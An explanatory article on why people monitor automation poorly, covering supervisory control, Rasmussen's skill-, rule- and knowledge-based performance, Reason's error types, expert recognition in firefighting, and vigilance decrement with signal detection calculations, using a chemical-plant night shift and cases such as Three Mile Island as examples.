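# Skill-based and knowledge-based performance, and why people monitor automation poorly

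## What people do when they oversee automation

In human oversight of automation, a machine does a job and a person is responsible for catching its failures. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room staff oversee power stations, drivers oversee cars that steer themselves, and programmers oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and changing files on their own. Laws and safety rules often require human oversight, on the assumption that a person can step in when the machine goes wrong. Psychologists have been testing parts of that assumption since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied why British airmen missed submarines on their radar. People are rather poor monitors, for several reasons that are easy to confuse.

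### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a study of military command systems by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, defines it as a process in which a person intermittently gives a computer commands and receives feedback from it, while the computer runs the task through its own sensors and motors. The intermittence matters because a supervisor may touch nothing for hours and learns about the machine only through its displays. A driver in an ordinary car, by contrast, corrects the steering every second or so and would feel a fault in it almost at once.

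Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six parts of overseeing automation: planning the work, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Planning and programming mostly come before the machine starts, and learning mostly comes afterwards. In everyday use, "oversight" means monitoring, diagnosing, and intervening.

Automation changes what people do rather than just reducing how much they do, and it can add new coordination work (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Cummings and colleagues describe the change as a move from skill-based behaviour, which is practised action that needs little thought, towards knowledge-based behaviour, which is reasoning from an understanding of the system. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that a designer who automates the easy parts of a job leaves the operator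 with the hard parts.

### The four steps of oversight

An operator is working the night shift at a largely automated chemical plant. A computer holds a tank at 80 degrees by opening and closing a valve that lets cooling water through. Then the pump that drives the water begins to fail. The temperature stays at 80 because the computer makes up for the weaker flow by opening the valve wider. Over the next hour, the valve creeps from half open, its normal position, to 90 per cent. Once it is fully open, the computer cannot add any more cooling, and the tank starts to heat up.

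To prevent that, the operator must do four things:

- **Notice** that something is wrong. Before any alarm sounds, the only sign is one number on one screen, drifting slowly.
- **Work out what** is wrong. A failing pump would explain the drift, but so would a blocked pipe, a faulty valve sensor or a reaction that is running hotter than usual.
- **Decide** what to do. She could start the spare pump, cut the flow of chemicals into the tank or shut the plant down, which is safe but expensive.
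- **Act**, by giving the command or by sending a colleague to turn a valve by hand, and then check that it worked.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses nearly the same division to estimate how often operators will fail. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) describes the method, which uses four functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution. It adds a fifth, coordination between teams, when several teams take part. A task fails if any function it needs fails.

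Under that rule, small chances of failure at each step combine into a much larger chance of failing overall. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator has a 1 in 20 chance of failing at each of the four steps, and that the chances are independent. She gets through all four with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81, so she fails nearly one time in five. The method also includes the chance that the work will take longer than the time available. If P<sub>c</sub> is the chance of failing at least one step and P<sub>t</sub> the chance of running out of time, the overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>). With a 1 in 10 chance of running out of time, the operator fails more than one time in four.

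The steps also require different abilities. To notice the valve, she has to spend hours watching numbers that are nearly always fine. Working out the cause and choosing a response may require very little of her if the fault has happened at the plant before and a written procedure covers it. But if she starts the spare pump and nothing improves, no procedure fits. She then has to reason from her mental model, her internal picture of how the plant works, about a situation that neither she nor the people who wrote the procedures ever met.

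The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, shows how oversight can fail even after operators notice that something is wrong. According to Cummings and colleagues, a water pump failed, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. Nothing in the control room showed that the valve was stuck, and no instrument showed the level of coolant in the core. The operators judged the coolant level from the level in another part of the system, which looked acceptable. Hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time, so they had plenty of signs of trouble. But they settled on several wrong explanations, passed over some of the evidence that did not fit, and took actions that made matters worse, and part of the core melted.

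Cummings and colleagues describe military operations in which long stretches of inactivity are followed by a burst of urgent decisions, and the operator must reorient herself before she can make them. The same description fits the night shift. The burst can be too much for one person to handle, even when the machine does all the manual work. They report a simulation of Tomahawk missile control in which operators who gave only high-level instructions did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

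### Approving and watching

An overseer can either approve each action before the system takes it, or watch the system run and stop it if she objects. Military engineers call the first management by consent and the second management by exception. Others say the human is "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second.

Approving an automated system's actions differs from watching them in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the night operator has to approve every change to the cooling valve and dozes off, the valve stays where it is, whereas if she is only watching, it keeps moving. Approval is therefore often safer where a halt does no harm, though in a chemical plant a halt may do a lot of harm. But operators can also approve requests without checking them. An operator who has agreed to four hundred sensible valve movements since midnight will probably not examine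 the next one carefully. Because she is shown every request, she doesn't have to work out when to pay attention, but she still has to notice which request is bad.

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must consent to a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator has about 15 seconds to veto one. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Between the two incidents, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy and fired at it. Cummings and colleagues write that crews typically left the system in automatic mode, and that investigators believed the problems lay in that mode. The radar was known to produce false targets when other batteries were nearby, and 15 seconds was too short to rule out a false target or to check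 by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. In the nuclear method's terms, the operator was almost certain to run out of time. These cases don't show whether requiring consent would have saved the aircraft, because an operator who trusted the same false picture might have approved the same launches.

Patriot crews could leave the system in automatic mode, and users of AI agents make a similar choice. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company Anthropic, can ask the user for permission before its next action or run with all actions approved in advance. According to Anthropic's summary of its usage data, reposted by CFA UK, new users choose full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and the share passes 40 per cent as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported in February 2026 that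 experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. So they move from approving actions to watching the agent. The two percentages fit either of two explanations: these users may be focusing on the actions that most need attention, or the agent may just get further into trouble before anyone stops it.

### Vigilance, fatigue, boredom, complacency and automation bias

These five words name different kinds of thing: an ability, a bodily and mental state, a feeling, a habit of checking and a way of reaching a judgement. People mix them up in everyday speech and sometimes in accident reports.

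The night shift requires vigilance, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the research, defines as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. The review distinguishes vigilance from arousal, which is how awake the body is, from alertness, which is a general readiness to respond with no particular target, and from sustained attention, which demands more intense processing. Driving down a long empty highway takes vigilance, while driving through a city at rush hour takes sustained attention. Many researchers use these terms interchangeably, which makes older studies harder to compare. A vigilance decrement is a drop in detection or a slowing of responses as a watch goes on, and it can affect an operator who is wide awake.

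Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Cabin Crew Fatigue Management* attributes it to sleep loss, long wakefulness, the time on the body clock, or workload. The American rule for nuclear plant workers, which FindLaw reproduces, is narrower and ties fatigue to inadequate rest. It distinguishes acute fatigue, from causes within the past 24 hours, from cumulative fatigue, which builds up over successive days of too little rest. An operator who got up at noon and is on her fourth night in a row may well have both. The aviation definition clearly covers someone who slept well and then did ten hours of hard mental work. The American rule covers that person less clearly, although it lists task demands among the causes of acute fatigue.

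Boredom, by contrast, is a feeling, and a good night's sleep does not prevent it. *The Unengaged Mind*, a paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes it as the unpleasant experience of wanting to engage in a satisfying activity and being unable to. On this account, a bored person fails to engage her attention, is aware of failing, and blames her surroundings for it. An operator with little to do is therefore not bored if she is content to sit quietly in front of a steady screen, though she may still be monitoring it poorly.

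Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. People who use the word as a criticism tend to forget this standard. If a cooling system fails once in twenty years, and slowly enough that an hourly check would catch it, an operator who checks it every hour is behaving sensibly. To call her complacent, an investigator has to work out how often she should have checked, without using the fact that the system later failed.

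Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on its silence, instead of examining the evidence oneself. Cummings and colleagues identify it in the crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The captain typed the first letter of a waypoint into the flight computer and accepted the first name it offered, which belonged to a point 132 miles away. The aircraft began a wide turn to the east, although the crew knew they should be flying straight in. They kept relying on the computer's navigation even as it grew confusing, and by the time they turned back, mountains were in the way. All but four of the people on board died.

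Complacency and automation bias are the hardest pair to distinguish. Complacency appears in how often an operator checks the system over many nights, while automation bias appears in a single judgement. An operator is complacent if she has stopped opening the cooling screen. She shows automation bias if she has the screen open, sees the valve at 90 per cent, and dismisses the reading because the computer has labelled it a sensor fault. The two overlap when she leaves the screen shut because no alarm has sounded.

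One person can easily suffer from most of these at once, because the same conditions cause them. At four in the morning, the operator is short of sleep and near the low point of her body clock. Nothing has happened for weeks, so she is bored and has come to see checking as wasted effort. Then the computer offers a comforting explanation, and accepting it is easier than thinking. From outside, all of this looks like a single missed signal, and the accident record may not show which cause was responsible. The cause still matters because the remedies differ. A nap would help with her fatigue, but it wouldn't restore a habit of checking that has weakened over years of trouble-free nights.

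### When does an overseer make a system safer?

An operator who oversees automation can make a plant safer or less safe. Let p be the chance that the automation fails on a given night. Let r be the share of those failures that she turns into safe outcomes, minus the share that she makes worse. Let w be the chance that, on a night when the automation works, she intervenes by mistake and causes an accident. If all accidents are equally bad, she makes the plant safer only when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × w.

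If automation fails one night in 1,000 and an overseer rescues half of the failures, she prevents more accidents than she causes only if she causes one on fewer than about one night in 2,000. If the automation improves to one failure in 10,000 nights and she still rescues half, that limit falls to about one night in 20,000. As automation improves, then, the overseer has fewer accidents to prevent and must make fewer mistakes to remain useful. Rarer failures also make her watch more boring and give her less practice at handling them. At Three Mile Island, the operators' actions made the situation worse for a time.

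r can be high where warnings come early, displays are clear and the operator has time to think, so this is not an argument against overseers in general. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) similarly says, in a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, that how well oversight works depends significantly on how an organisation designs it and carries it out. According to a post on Verfassungsblog (2025), an academic blog on constitutional law, it remains unclear whether the mere presence of a human brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

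A symbolic overseer may be worse than none. In the calculation above, p is the same with or without an operator. But if the plant's owner buys a cheaper controller because somebody will be watching it, p goes up, and the operator has to offset that increase before she makes the plant any safer.

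## Skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based performance

The number of failures an operator can recover from depends partly on the kind of thinking they require. In 1983, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had designed a control room for a nuclear reactor, divided human performance into three kinds. He had earlier recorded experienced workers at thermal power stations as they talked through their work. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) recounts that these workers said very little about how they reached their conclusions. They seemed to know what was going on and where to look next, and they rarely mentioned plans or alternatives. They described much more of their reasoning when a task was unfamiliar.

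To act sensibly, a person needs an internal picture of how her surroundings will respond. Rasmussen classified performance by whether this picture is a feel for movement, a store of rules, or a mental model of how the system works.

### The three levels

Skill-based performance is smooth, practised action that runs without conscious control once started. It begins with an intention, as when the night operator at the chemical plant decides to open the cooling screen and moves the mouse there without further thought. In fast work, the senses are too slow to guide movement through a series of small corrections. Rasmussen cites an experiment by Richard Pew in which people tracked a target that swung back and forth. At somewhere between half a swing and one full swing per second, they stopped correcting their errors and began to produce the whole pattern themselves. On Rasmussen's account, the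 senses then serve mainly to keep the internal picture up to date. The person cannot explain how she does it, just as most cyclists cannot explain how they balance.

Watching instruments is partly a skill too. Rasmussen's chapter in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes experiments in which John Senders had subjects respond to several dials that fluctuated at different speeds. Their behaviour fitted a theorem from signal engineering, by which an observer has to look at a reading at twice the frequency of its fastest fluctuation to follow it. A needle that wavers no faster than once every ten seconds therefore needs a look every five seconds. Data from pilots in real flights were consistent with this. People seem to learn how often to look at each dial without being able to state the rule. By the same logic, an operator will seldom look at the cooling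 valve after learning that it hardly ever moves.

In rule-based performance, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure. She has learned to connect a cue with an action, so when the low-flow alarm sounds, for example, she starts the spare pump. The rule may come from her own experience, a colleague, a written procedure or a problem she once worked out for herself. She knows she could act otherwise, and she can usually say which rule she followed. She may never spell out the goal, because following the rule achieves it.

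People keep rules that have worked before, and a rule can work for years without the person knowing why. Rasmussen also expected people to save effort by using only as many cues as they need to choose among the actions they have in mind. If an operator knows of two explanations for a high valve reading, she will probably look for evidence that distinguishes them and miss evidence for a third.

When no known rule fits, she has to use knowledge-based performance, reasoning from a mental model of the system towards an explicit goal. She works out what she wants, thinks of possible plans, and tests each one by trying it or imagining the result. She can describe much of this reasoning because she does it in conscious steps. The name is a little misleading, since an experienced operator uses a lot of knowledge at every level. Rasmussen meant only knowledge of how the system works inside, and he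 suggested "model-based" as another name.

Those steps take time, and the operator can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once. She therefore has to think through a web of causes one link at a time, and Rasmussen found that people seldom go back to try a different line of reasoning. Thinking more abstractly can make this easier. The operator can work out what should be happening by reasoning down from the plant's purpose. For example, the tank must stay at 80 degrees, so heat must leave as fast as the reaction makes it, so water must flow. To explain why that isn't happening, she has to reason up from the physical parts. A worn pump, for instance, moves less water, so the computer opens the valve wider. Rasmussen found both directions of reasoning in the recorded speech of people diagnosing faults.

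Rasmussen treats following a rule as a separate kind of performance, which people often overlook when they divide work into skills and judgement. An operator who works through an emergency procedure line by line is acting consciously, so she isn't using a skill in Rasmussen's sense, but she doesn't need to understand the plant either. This matters when deciding whether she is fit to oversee the plant, because she can pass every drill by matching situations to procedures and may still not know what to do when a fault has no procedure.

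A single task usually involves more than one level. While the operator reasons about the pump, she also follows the plant's rule for logging an abnormal reading and types the entry automatically. Reasoning can also prepare responses at the other levels. Rasmussen's chapter describes Amalberti and Deblon's study of fighter pilots, in which expert pilots rehearsed likely events before an attack mission so that they could respond automatically if one occurred.

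### Signals, signs and symbols

Rasmussen also described how people read instruments at each level, using a flow meter as his example. An operator who is turning a valve to hold the needle on a mark reads the meter as a signal, a continuous quantity that guides her hand. If she has learned that a certain reading with the valve shut means she should recalibrate the meter, she reads it as a sign, which selects a rule. If the needle still shows flow after she recalibrates the meter, she has to work out what could move water through a closed valve, such as a leak. She is then reading the meter as a symbol, which stands for something in her mental model and which she can reason with. A sign can prompt an action, but an operator cannot work out from a sign alone how a plant will respond to an unfamiliar fault.

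Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, a blog post from January 2026, gives everyday examples: a thermometer is a signal, a red traffic light is a sign, and a computer service's error logs are symbols. The examples show that each type takes more effort to interpret than the last, but they also suggest that the type is a property of the display. For Rasmussen, it depends on what the reader intends and expects. A nurse who sees 39 degrees on a thermometer and gives paracetamol is reading it as a sign. A designer can still make some interpretations easier than others, which is the aim of ecological interface design.

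Rasmussen quotes testimony from the Three Mile Island operators that shows what can go wrong. One gauge showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. An operator, Frederick, told Congress that he had thought this meant there was too much water in the system. "I was interpreting the gage based on the emergency procedure," he said. He was reading the level as a sign, using a procedure that covered only the accidents the designers had foreseen. In those accidents, a high level did mean too much water, and the natural response was to add less.

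The operator needed to read the pressuriser level as a symbol. Coolant was escaping through the stuck relief valve at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed more water into the pressuriser. The level could therefore be high while the reactor was losing coolant. To see this, the operator had to ask what physical conditions could produce the reading, and he had no rule to prompt the question.

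Another operator, Faust, said that nobody had written a procedure for what was happening, and the crew were still "trying to determine which procedure to go by". Rasmussen took this as a sign of how hard it is to stop looking for a rule that doesn't exist. Both men were explaining themselves after a disaster, so they had reason to stress the flaws in the procedures and instruments. But Frederick had a fair complaint that hardly any instruments directly measured what was happening in the system, so even an operator who reasoned well would have had little information to work with.

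### How practice changes the level

Practice tends to move work from reasoning towards skill. Rasmussen compared his levels with the phases of learning that the American psychologist Paul Fitts had described. In the early, or cognitive, phase, a learner thinks about what to do. In the intermediate, or associative, phase, she learns which actions go with which cues. In the final, or autonomous, phase, she performs the action automatically. A trainee at the plant might first work out from a diagram why she must open the spare pump's inlet before she starts it. After a few weeks she just remembers the order, and after a few years she does it while talking to a colleague.

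In his 1993 chapter, Rasmussen wrote that automatic patterns form while conscious rules supervise the work, and that the rules then decay, so practice does not simply make the reasoning faster. Errors are likely while the skill is still incomplete and the rules are already fading. With practice, a person also begins to read her instruments as signs instead of symbols. Many people skip the reasoning phase and pick up their rules from colleagues or by trial and error, so an operator with twenty years' experience may have excellent rules but a poor mental model.

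People shift back toward knowledge-based performance when no rule fits, or when an action does not have the expected effect. Even then, they may resist having to reason. Naikar refers to considerable evidence that workers prefer skill-based and rule-based performance and are more efficient at it. Rasmussen was concerned that overlearned routines would interfere with reasoning in unfamiliar situations, though he said this interference was very difficult to study.

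Automation can also remove the prompt to start thinking. While the computer makes up for the failing pump, the night operator sees nothing unusual in the temperature reading.

### Errors at each level

James Reason, a British psychologist, built a classification of errors on Rasmussen's levels. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he separates failures to carry out a plan from failures of the plan itself. In a skill-based error, the plan is sound, but the person does something she didn't intend (a slip) or forgets a step (a lapse). She makes a rule-based mistake if she misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one. She makes a knowledge-based mistake if she has to reason through a novel situation and her mental model is incomplete or wrong.

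The failing pump at the chemical plant could defeat the night operator in any of these ways:

- **Slip:** She means to start the spare pump, but clicks the symbol next to it and stops a mixer.
- **Lapse:** She starts the spare pump, answers the phone, and forgets to open the pump's outlet.
- **Rule-based mistake:** High valve readings at this plant have nearly always come from a faulty sensor, so she logs a sensor fault and carries on.
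- **Knowledge-based mistake:** She knows of no rule for a slow drift without an alarm. She reasons that the reaction must be running hot, and she cuts the flow of chemicals into the tank.

To notice an error, she has to compare what happened with what should have happened. This is easy after the slip, because the mixer stops and she knows she didn't mean to stop it. The lapse is harder to notice because she took no action at the outlet, so she isn't watching for a result there.

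In the rule-based mistake, she logs a sensor fault as she planned. To notice the mistake, she would have to question the rule, but she has stopped looking because the rule seemed to settle the matter. The knowledge-based mistake may be the hardest to notice, because she has no correct answer to compare with her own. In this case she also appears to be right, because with fewer chemicals reacting, the tank produces less heat and the valve closes a little. Meanwhile, the pump keeps wearing out. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason as saying that mistakes can pass unnoticed for long periods, and that people may still argue about them after they are found.

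Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, looked for these patterns in incident reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Most of the errors were lapses and mistakes, and in most of those cases air traffic control had to intervene. The reports contained relatively few slips, apparently because pilots corrected them before anything reportable happened. That guess is reasonable, but incident reports can't confirm it because pilots don't report slips they correct quickly.

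In Alexander, pilots had trouble detecting their own lapses, much as they did with mistakes. Most of the lapses were found incidentally, during routine checks of the aircraft's settings and performance. This doesn't fit the idea that skill-based errors are easy to catch, because Reason classes both slips and lapses as skill-based. Whether an error leaves a visible sign may matter as much for detection as the level at which it occurs.

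Experience prevents some errors but makes others more likely. University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* lists several of Reason's explanations for why people misapply good rules. One is rule strength, meaning that the more often a rule has worked, the more readily a person uses it, even when another fits better. Another is the first exception, which for the night operator would be the first high valve reading that is real. At the skill-based level, attention can also cause errors, because someone who stops to check a practised sequence at the wrong moment may lose her place and skip or repeat a step.

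Errors at different levels can have the same result. In one of Reason's medical examples, a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems, which is a rule-based mistake. In another, a junior doctor doesn't adjust the dose because he doesn't know that kidney disease requires it, which is a knowledge-based mistake. Both patients get the wrong dose, but a clearer formula would help only the physician, because the junior doctor doesn't know he needs one.

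The level at which an error occurs also does not determine how much harm it does. Reason points out that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is only embarrassing, but an operator's slip at Chernobyl in 1986 was one of the events that led to the reactor explosion.

### Blurred boundaries and expert recognition

Rasmussen acknowledged that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based performance is not quite distinct, and that it shifts with training and attention. Smith (2002), in *Rasmussen's (1983) "Typical Levels of Performance" Omega*, draws a test from his account in which performance is rule-based if the person can explain their rule in words, and skill-based otherwise. This test can mislead because people can invent a plausible rule afterwards, or recite one that they stopped consulting years ago.

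Errors are also hard to assign to a single level. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, which used Reason's categories, found that some errors fitted more than one. Anyone who reports the share of accidents from each level should therefore explain how they classified the doubtful cases. The overlap matters less for Rasmussen's purpose, which was to help designers predict roughly what kind of thinking a display would require.

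Experts are a harder case because they can be quick in situations that look new. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents they had commanded. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. The commanders rarely felt that they had chosen anything, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. At 127 of the 156 points, the commanders recognised the situation as a typical one and knew what to do. They compared options in less than 12 per cent of cases.

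From these interviews, Klein and his colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, a commander recognises a situation as typical and so knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what action is usual. If he has any doubt, he imagines carrying out the action. If it seems to work, he goes ahead. If it doesn't, he changes it or thinks of another. He takes the first option that is good enough rather than looking for the best one.

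One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined his crew turning her over and realized that this would endanger both her and them. A standard rescue strap had the same drawback, and he could think of no simple way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He had considered four options one at a time in less than a minute, without comparing them with each other.

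The belt was made for a firefighter in a heavy coat, and the woman slipped out of it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

This rescue is hard to place in Rasmussen's scheme. The commander began with standard equipment for a familiar kind of emergency, which looks rule-based. But when he imagined how the harness would pull on her back, he was reasoning about physical causes, which is knowledge-based. Naikar places the recognition-primed model mainly at the rule-based level and treats the diagnosis and mental simulation as additional activities. Rasmussen linked the model to rule-based performance in one part of his 1993 chapter and to skill-based performance in another.

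Klein and colleagues had also looked for commanders applying procedural rules, and found none. They could not find a rule that a complete novice could safely use. "If the firefighters are in danger, remove them" is useful only to someone who can tell that they are in danger. Once they allowed a rule to depend on that kind of perception, they found the border between following a rule and recognising a situation "very blurred". Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies supervisory control, has since added expertise to the scheme as a separate level.

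Expert recognition can help even when the expert doesn't understand what is happening. In one of the incidents, a firefighter led his men into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source was in the basement. He put his decision down to a sixth sense, but the researchers thought he had noticed that this fire didn't fit the pattern he knew, in which heat, noise and the effect of water go together.

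These findings rely on commanders' memories of incidents that often happened months or years earlier, so they are better evidence of what commanders were aware of than of how their minds worked. The share of decisions made by recognition also varies with the people and the decisions. In a chapter that compares five studies, Klein and colleagues report 80 per cent for these commanders, including trivial decisions. In a second study of fire commanders, which excluded trivial decisions, the figure was 58 per cent for experts and 46 per cent for novices. It was 42 per cent for tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training and 60 per cent for experienced design engineers, who were under no time pressure. The researchers counted a decision as analytical if it showed any sign of comparison, so these figures may understate how much people relied on recognition.

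The experts' speed also depended on having seen similar situations before. One fire in the 1988 study broke out at an oil and gas pumping station, where a ruptured tank sent flames more than 50 feet high. The local commanders had never dealt with anything like it. They argued and floundered for two days, then took the third day off to plan. "Our heads were like stone," one of them said. The fire took a week to contain, and the researchers credit the outcome largely to outside consultants, who had fought fires of that size and saw immediately what to do. Expert recognition can handle a variation on a familiar emergency, but it gave the local commanders little help with this unfamiliar one. People who oversee reliable automation may see so few failures that most failures are unfamiliar to them.

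### Comparison with fast and slow thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a simpler scheme, a dual-process theory in which fast thinking is automatic and effortless and slow thinking is deliberate and effortful. Skill-based performance is fast and knowledge-based performance is usually slow, so this scheme can seem like a substitute for Rasmussen's levels.

Rule-based performance does not fit either half. An operator who recognises an alarm and starts the spare pump acts quickly, but she chooses consciously and can explain her choice. Working through an unfamiliar forty-step procedure is slow and takes concentration, but it requires no more understanding of the plant than starting the pump did. The fire commander on the overpass was quick, yet he spent part of that minute imagining physical consequences in some detail. Speed and effort are therefore poor guides to whether someone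 is reasoning from a mental model.

A sliding scale would fit some of these cases better. Klein (2008) describes Kenneth Hammond's cognitive continuum theory, in which decisions rely on intuition and analysis to varying degrees, depending on conditions such as the time and information available. Klein discusses it alongside Rasmussen's levels and his own model, and notes that the three lines of research independently reached similar conclusions. But a scale from intuition to analysis has no obvious place for the operator with the forty-step procedure, who uses little of either.

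The division into fast and slow thinking may be good enough for research on biases in judgement, where Kahneman applied it, but in human oversight it can lead to the wrong remedy. If an operator understands the plant well but has misapplied a rule, telling her to slow down and think may be enough. If she doesn't understand the plant, she can still misinterpret the valve reading, however long she spends on it.

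## How detection falls during a long watch

The night operator has to notice the valve reading before she can interpret it. In 1943, Royal Air Force radar operators were hunting German submarines from aircraft over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The air force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. Mackworth also wanted to establish how long a shift should last, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

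### The clock test

Mackworth's test reproduced the dullest part of radar work and little else. A person sat alone and watched a black pointer move round a blank clock face. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a research review for American nuclear sites that post sentries, reports that the pointer moved 0.3 inches once a second and occasionally moved 0.6 inches instead. The person had to press a key at each double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* puts these at about 12 per half-hour, so roughly one jump in 150 was a signal. Each signal lasted less than a second, and anyone who missed it could not look again.

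*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter, reports that accuracy dropped by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Mackworth found a similar vigilance decrement with a simulated radar screen and with a listening task in which people had to pick out tones that lasted slightly too long.

He then looked for ways to prevent the decline. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent describes the results in *Perception and Communication* (1958). When two men took alternate half-hours, performance stayed roughly level, so half an hour's rest was enough for a full recovery. When a man heard over a loudspeaker after each signal whether he had caught or missed it, he kept up his early performance for the full two hours. Benzedrine, an amphetamine, had the same effect, while dummy tablets had none.

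Other people received a telephone call after an hour, asking them to do even better. Their detection rate recovered completely, but only for about half an hour. Mackworth also tried urging people without a call. He gave them a second display, on which a pointer would enter a danger zone, and told them to be especially alert when it did. Their detection rate fell as much as that of people who had no such instruction, so the call may have worked because it interrupted a dull task, regardless of what the caller said. But Shalev notes that people who were waiting for the call did worse overall.

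Feedback is hard to provide outside a laboratory because somebody has to know when the signals are coming. Nobody at the chemical plant knows when a pump will fail, which is one reason some employers insert test signals. Keeping the watcher busy is easier, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews kept people active the whole time by having them press a second key for every ordinary jump of the clock, and their detection still declined.

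Changing the signal made more difference. On Mackworth's simulated radar, detection of bright echoes fell little during the watch, but detection of dim ones fell sharply. Fraser had people look for an oversized circle in a series of circles. Detection fell as usual when each circle was shown for one second, but not when each was shown for more than two seconds. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials for a dangerous reading that stayed until they responded, and they were no slower at the end than at the beginning.

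The night operator's cooling valve reading is more like one of those dials than the clock, because it will still show 90 per cent if she looks ten minutes later. That should protect her somewhat from the decrement, but performance can stay steady and still be poor. In the dial test, people noticed only about a third of the dangerous readings within ten seconds.

### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

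An observer may report fewer signals as a watch goes on because she has become worse at telling them from everything else, or because she sees them as well as ever but has become less willing to report a doubtful one. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from hits (reports when there is a signal) alone, so they use signal detection theory, which also takes into account false alarms (reports when there isn't one).

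The theory assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence. A double jump usually looks longer than a single one, but perception is imprecise, so some double jumps look short and some single jumps look long. On a graph of the strength of the evidence, the signals form one bell curve and the non-signals form another, and the two overlap. The observer reports every event whose evidence exceeds some cut-off. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the response criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off:

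d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1, and 16 per cent about −1. If c is 0, the cut-off lies halfway between the curves. A higher c means the observer demands more evidence.

Suppose an observer reports 85 per cent of signals and 5 per cent of non-signals early in a watch. The z values are 1.04 and −1.64, so d′ is about 2.7 and c is 0.30. An hour later, she reports only 70 per cent of signals. If her false alarm rate has dropped to 1.5 per cent, d′ is still about 2.7, but c has risen to 0.82. She can see the signals as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting them.

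If her false alarms are still at 5 per cent, d′ has fallen to about 2.2, and she has become worse at telling signals from non-signals. Her c also rises, to 0.56, even though she reports the same share of non-signals as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves and that midpoint has moved.

She may also have stopped watching for short periods. If she looks elsewhere about 18 per cent of the time and otherwise performs as before, her hit rate falls to 70 per cent and her false-alarm rate to 4.1 per cent. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher c, although neither changed while she was watching.

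| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 70% | 1.5% | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Later, with lapses | 70% | 4.1% | 2.3 | 0.61 |

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. An observer who has become too cautious can return to detecting 85 per cent of signals by reporting more doubtful cases, and her false alarms will rise only to their earlier rate of 5 per cent. Her manager can help by asking her to do this and by no longer blaming her for false alarms.

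The same advice leads to many false alarms if her sensitivity has fallen. To catch 85 per cent of signals with a d′ of 2.2, she would have to report about 13 per cent of non-signals. In a thousand events that include ten signals, she would raise about 130 false alarms instead of 50, and find one or two more signals. It would be better to make the signals clearer, slow the events down or let her rest. If she isn't looking at the screen, advice about doubtful cases won't help, and she needs a break or an alarm that reaches her wherever she is looking.

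### The dispute over sensitivity

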